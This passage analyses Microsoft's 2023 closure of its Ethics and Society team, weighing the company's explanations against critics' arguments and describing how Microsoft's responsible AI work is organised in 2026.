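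The Times also cited three people involved who said that ethics experts working on the chatbot could not get answers about what data OpenAI had used to build its systems. Crampton responded that experts from across Microsoft had worked on Bing and that key people had seen the training data. If both accounts are right, some of the ethics experts were not among those key people.

If Microsoft had already decided in October to phase the team out, Montgomery was misleading its members in the December email. It seems more likely that the company decided after the email, while it was also looking for 10,000 jobs to cut. The daily meetings are also relevant to the dispute over why the team closed, because they show that the last members were already working closely with a product team on one of the company's most important launches.

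### Crampton's account

Crampton's post of May 1 is Microsoft's fullest explanation. She wrote that in 2022 the company invested in the team responsible for the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives business customers access to models such as GPT-4. That year it also moved members of Ethics and Society into user research and design teams that could use their expertise. It then made what she called the "hard decision" to wind down the rest of Ethics and Society, which affected seven people.

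This closely matches Platformer's account. In both, most members moved to other teams before the last seven lost their jobs. Mackie, in *Microsoft Said To Be Hiring for 'Responsible AI' Efforts*, read the post as largely confirming the earlier report.

Montgomery and Crampton gave different reasons. Montgomery, speaking privately to the people affected, first cited pressure from the top to ship quickly. Crampton, writing after weeks of bad publicity, said the decision was based on Microsoft's experience of which structures get responsible AI practices adopted across the company. She did not mention pressure to ship, the recording or the 10,000 job cuts.

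According to her post, Scott and Brad Smith jointly chaired the Responsible AI Council, which oversees this work across Microsoft. Scott, one of the two executives whose pressure Montgomery cited, was therefore also formally responsible for making sure the company's AI was safe to ship.

The recording supports part of Crampton's explanation. Montgomery was already talking in October about moving work into the product teams, so Microsoft did not invent that reason after the criticism began. But he said a smaller central team would carry on, and Crampton did not explain what had changed by March. The transferred staff had been in their new jobs for only about five months, which is little time to learn whether the arrangement worked. She was probably referring to Microsoft's experience with its older programs for privacy, security and accessibility, which she named as models.

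Montgomery was not addressing the public, so he had less reason than Crampton to polish his explanation, but his recorded words concern only the October transfers. Crampton's post gives a reason for the closure but no evidence, such as an internal review or a comparison of the two arrangements, that would let an outsider check it.

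## What critics said about the closure and how Microsoft answered

Members of the team were the first to criticize the closure. One employee told Platformer that the decision left a basic gap in the design of AI products and exposed the business and "human beings to risk." Members also denied that they had been an obstacle and said they had generally tried to support product development.

Most outside critics relied on Platformer's report. In the Fortune column *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, Meyer (2023) wrote that it was easy to see the layoffs as "the removal of bothersome friction" during a race between companies. He also mentioned a more ordinary explanation, that technology companies were cutting jobs anyway and arguably redundant roles were an obvious target. In Windows Central's *Backlash erupts as Microsoft cuts AI ethics staff*, Samuel Tolbert (2023) argued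 that a company spending billions on AI had to be careful not to rob people of their work, and that cutting this team did not inspire confidence.

Duri Long, who studies how people interact with AI at Northwestern University, told Popular Science that the closure's timing worried her because Microsoft was adding ChatGPT to its products while people were still learning what the technology would do to society. She considered dedicated ethics teams vital. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, spoke to Ars Technica. According to a rough repost of that article, Kowatek's *Microsoft cut a key AI ethics team*, she was especially disappointed because Microsoft had managed to bring together such a talented group.

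Other critics addressed the whole industry. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called it "shocking" that companies were letting go of so many responsible AI staff when they arguably needed more, according to Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*. Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, listed examples: Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, Twitter had cut its ethical AI team that November, and Amazon had laid off a similar unit at its streaming service Twitch in March 2023. By October, Alayande and Hampton (2023), in *What will it take for AI to be used responsibly?*, treated the layoffs as a sign that companies had made responsible AI a lower priority.

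The list is weak evidence of why Microsoft acted, because the companies' situations differed. Twitter made its cut within a week of Elon Musk becoming chief executive, Google denied reports that it was cutting back, and Meta said most of its team had moved to product groups. Still, the timing suggests that the companies were under similar pressures.

In May 2023, Michael Atleson, an attorney at the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, advised companies against firing AI ethics staff. He wrote in *The Luring Test* that such cuts "might not be a good look" if the commission asked whether a company had properly assessed its risks. He named no company, but Nextgov's *FTC Issues Warning About Generative AI Misuse* (2023) connected the warning with layoffs at Microsoft, Twitch and Twitter. His point was about what a company could prove to a regulator,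 and he did not say that Microsoft's products had become more dangerous.

### The argument and its premises

No critic laid out the whole argument step by step, but most of them relied on some version of this one:

1. Microsoft's principles were too general for product teams to apply without help.
2. Ethics and Society provided that help, and no other group did.
3. Microsoft closed the team just as it was speeding up its AI launches.
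4. Microsoft's products therefore became riskier.

There is good evidence, some of it from Microsoft, that product teams needed help. Three years after the closure, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes guidance that turns policy requirements into steps engineers can carry out, and direct access to experts. Microsoft would have little need for either if product teams could work from the principles alone.

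The claim that nobody else provided this help is harder to support. Platformer itself noted that three groups were still working on responsible AI, and Ars Technica identified them as the Office of Responsible AI, Aether and RAISE. RAISE's work with engineers covered at least part of the same job. Former Ethics and Society members who had moved to product design teams could also have continued their work there.

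The critics' narrower claim, that Microsoft no longer had a dedicated team connecting its principles to product design, is better supported. Microsoft did not dispute it, but answered that people in other parts of the company were now responsible for the work.

Grant and Weise reported in the New York Times (reprinted by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*) that Nadella decided in the summer of 2022 that AI was ready, and then pushed every product team to adopt it. In March 2023, the month of the closure, Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, told colleagues by email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things they could fix later. He thought the first company to launch would win in the long run, and that a few weeks could decide the winner.

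Crampton told the Times that six years of work on AI ethics had allowed Microsoft to "move nimbly and thoughtfully." This is partly fair, since a company can safely move faster once it has written its rules and trained its staff. But five current and former employees told Grant and Weise that product teams did not consistently follow the rules from Crampton's office, and that nobody consistently enforced them.

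That complaint is also a problem for the critics, because if Microsoft's main problem was weak enforcement, keeping Ethics and Society would not have solved it. The team could only advise. Even if the first three premises are true, closing the team made the products riskier only if the team would have changed them. The evidence for this is mixed, because Microsoft and the employees who spoke to Platformer disagree about how much the Bing Image Creator memo changed.

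### What Microsoft's staffing figures show

Microsoft's defense became more specific over seven weeks. The company first told Platformer that it had increased the number of people in product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for applying the principles. A spokesperson then told Meyer that growing investment had sometimes meant "adjusting team structures to be more effective." By March 29, the company had told Bove that it had "hundreds" of employees working on AI ethics.

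Crampton wrote on Microsoft's blog on May 1 that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. For the other 220 or so, it was a core part of a wider job.

Seven people are about 5% of 129, so the closure in March did not end most of Microsoft's work on responsible AI. Crampton's figures are a good answer to some headlines that gave the impression the company had fired its AI ethicists.

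The staff numbers are a weaker answer to the critics' main argument. Crampton wrote that the number had grown since 2017 but gave no earlier count, so readers cannot tell whether it rose or fell in the months around the closure. The 350 may include people who had moved out of Ethics and Society, regardless of their new work. They also included people in policy and sales, and Crampton did not say how many of them helped designers apply the principles to a product. The total also does not show whether any of them could delay a launch, or whether they reported to someone who wanted it to go ahead.

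She promised more hiring, more full-time posts and an update within months. The section on people in Microsoft's 2026 report gives many training figures, such as the 99% of employees who had completed a conduct course that covers responsible AI, but no staff count to compare with hers.

### A central team or specialists in every product team

Crampton's main argument was that "a single team or a single discipline" could not have met Microsoft's objectives, so the company had spread the work across its business groups.

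The critics and Microsoft disagreed over whether the company still needed a central team of product specialists alongside its other responsible AI groups. Ethics and Society had never been Microsoft's only such group, and its former members were not asking for it to be, so Microsoft's answer, taken literally, responds to something the critics had not proposed.

A central team is one group of specialists that serves many product teams and has its own manager. In the embedded model, the specialists work in the product teams and report to those teams' managers.

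Specialists embedded in a product team can attend its planning meetings and question a feature before anyone builds it, while a central team may not hear of the feature until the product team asks for help. Central specialists can be just as involved in a product's decisions, as Ethics and Society was with the meeting-room device and later with Bing, but only on a few products at a time.

The number of products now makes this a serious limitation. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. A team of 30 would have had to review more than 80 per person, leaving no time for the interviews and alternative designs that the meeting-room device received. Microsoft had far fewer such products in 2020, when the team was at its largest, so the case for spreading the work is stronger today.

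Specialists embedded in product teams have less freedom to object than those in a central team. Suppose a specialist working on an image generator wants to delay its launch by a month to protect artists. If she is embedded, she has to persuade the manager whose launch she would be delaying. That manager also assesses her performance and can tell her to work on something else. In a central team, she has a separate manager who can support her and decide that the problem deserves attention even if the product team never asked about it. She also has colleagues who may have seen the same problem in other products.

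Ethics and Society had only some of this freedom. It could choose to test Bing Image Creator and write an unwelcome memo about it, but it worked under executives who were in a hurry to ship products. A team that reported to the company's president or its lawyers would have been safer, but engineers might have been less willing to let it into their daily meetings.

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that when she visited Microsoft several years earlier, it had embedded ethical principles across the organization, but that this was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the center. Her opinion was based on a visit rather than a study, but it is plausible, because embedded specialists who come under pressure from their own managers need someone elsewhere in the company to turn to.

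Microsoft appears to have since created a body that can stop a release, a power Ethics and Society never had. Ken Archer, who joined the company in early 2024 and leads a responsible AI team, described it in *How Do We Make Sure AI Is Fair, Safe, and Secure?*, an interview in Tufts Now for the university where he studied. Archer said that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had blocked several high-profile releases and that attempts to appeal its decisions to more senior people had never succeeded. When the board flags a problem, the product team goes to Archer's team, which builds the necessary protection.

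This arrangement gives advice more force. A product manager can ignore a memo but has a strong reason to call Archer's team if the launch would otherwise be blocked. However, Archer was speaking about his own employer and did not name any of the blocked releases, so outsiders cannot check how serious the problems were or how long the delays lasted.

### Bing's chatbot as a test

Microsoft released the new version of Bing on Tuesday, February 7, 2023 (Mollman, 2023), four weeks before it closed the team. Meyer wrote that the safeguards on Bing's chatbot had not been enough to stop it from "behaving like a toxic creep."

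The closure cannot have caused that failure. The October cut could have contributed, since it left so few specialists. But those who remained attended the Bing team's daily meetings, and Microsoft still released the product with serious faults.

A critic of the closure could say that the team was by then too small to make a difference, and a defender could reply that it made little difference at any size. The Image Creator memo gives the defender some support, because the team wrote it before the tool's October launch, probably while it still had most of its members, and Microsoft did not adopt the memo's main proposals. But this suggests that the team needed more authority, which closing it did not provide.

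Bing is better evidence of the team's judgment. In May, Atleson expressed the same worry as the team about chatbots' humanlike style, warning that personal pronouns and emojis could lead people to trust them too much. In 2026, Microsoft described a new Sensitive Interactions Policy that requires techniques to prevent humanlike behavior and sets limits to help users avoid emotional entanglement. By then the company had seen years of chatbot use, so it may not have taken the idea from the team. But the team had raised the problem within weeks of the launch, and Microsoft later found it important enough for a company-wide rule.

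### Who does the work in 2026

Microsoft has continued in the direction that Crampton defended. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) says that the company is tying governance more closely to engineers' ordinary work, and has trained thousands of engineers and product managers. Several groups and rules now cover parts of what Ethics and Society did:

| Group or document | What it does | Overlap with Ethics and Society |
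|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Council | Brings senior executives together every quarter to oversee the program | Small, because it oversees the whole company |
| Office of Responsible AI | Reviews sensitive uses and advises on new capabilities | Considerable where no formal rule exists yet |
| Division leads and champions | Help product groups follow the Responsible AI Standard day to day | The closest match for explaining how principles apply |
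| Archer's team | Builds protections for products that the safety board flags | Practical help, mainly with safety and security |
| Draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct | Sets out how Microsoft's own models should behave | Very little |

The Office of Responsible AI now does some of the team's old work in areas that have no rules yet. In 2025 it started an Emerging Technologies program to give product teams early guidance on capabilities that formal policy may not yet cover, such as AI systems that remember their users or operate a computer. The office has handled more than 1,900 sensitive-use cases since 2019, over 450 of them in the year to June 2026. These counts measure the reviewers' workload, but not how many products they changed.

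Microsoft now groups the office with its work on accessibility, privacy, digital safety, human rights and supply chains, according to the company's *Building trusted and trustworthy technology*. Jenny Lay-Flurrie was vice president of the Trusted Technology Group in October 2026, according to the company's blog page *Responsible AI*. Grouping these subjects could help the office's experts learn from older programs, including the ones Crampton named as models, but it does not put designers and researchers into product teams.

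Microsoft relies partly on software for routine issues. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and a tool directs them to the requirements that apply. This is probably the only practical way to deal with thousands of releases, but it works less well for harms that nobody has thought to include in the questions. Ethics and Society's open-ended exercises were most useful for those harms.

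The draft code of conduct has a different purpose. Microsoft's AI division opened it to public comment in September 2026 with *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft concentrates on keeping humans in control of very powerful AI and will guide model development from 2027. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the draft prohibits certain actions by models. A product team could build on a model that followed the code perfectly and still design something that harmed people who never used it.

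Some of the people and ideas behind the team's methods are still at Microsoft. Steph Ballard, who helped create the game Judgment Call, is the company's director of responsible AI practice, according to the University of Washington Information School's *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety* (2026). Ballard still draws on value sensitive design, the approach behind the game, and now helps set baseline security requirements for teams building AI. Microsoft has also held workshops with teenagers to write guidance on AI companions, and has designed technology with communities in East Africa and South Asia.

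Microsoft therefore still does most of the kinds of work that Ethics and Society did, some of it on a much larger scale. But none of the groups in the table clearly studies the people a product would affect, including those who would never use it, and then takes alternative designs to the engineers, as the team did. Archer said the field had moved from fairness toward content safety and then security, and most of the problems he listed are faults in what a system produces or reveals.

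As a result, harms to bystanders can get less attention. Microsoft says in its 2026 report that the developers of its first two image models, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, focused on explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks. These are serious harms, and a filter can catch many of them. The key risks did not include the loss of income that Ethics and Society had warned artists could suffer.
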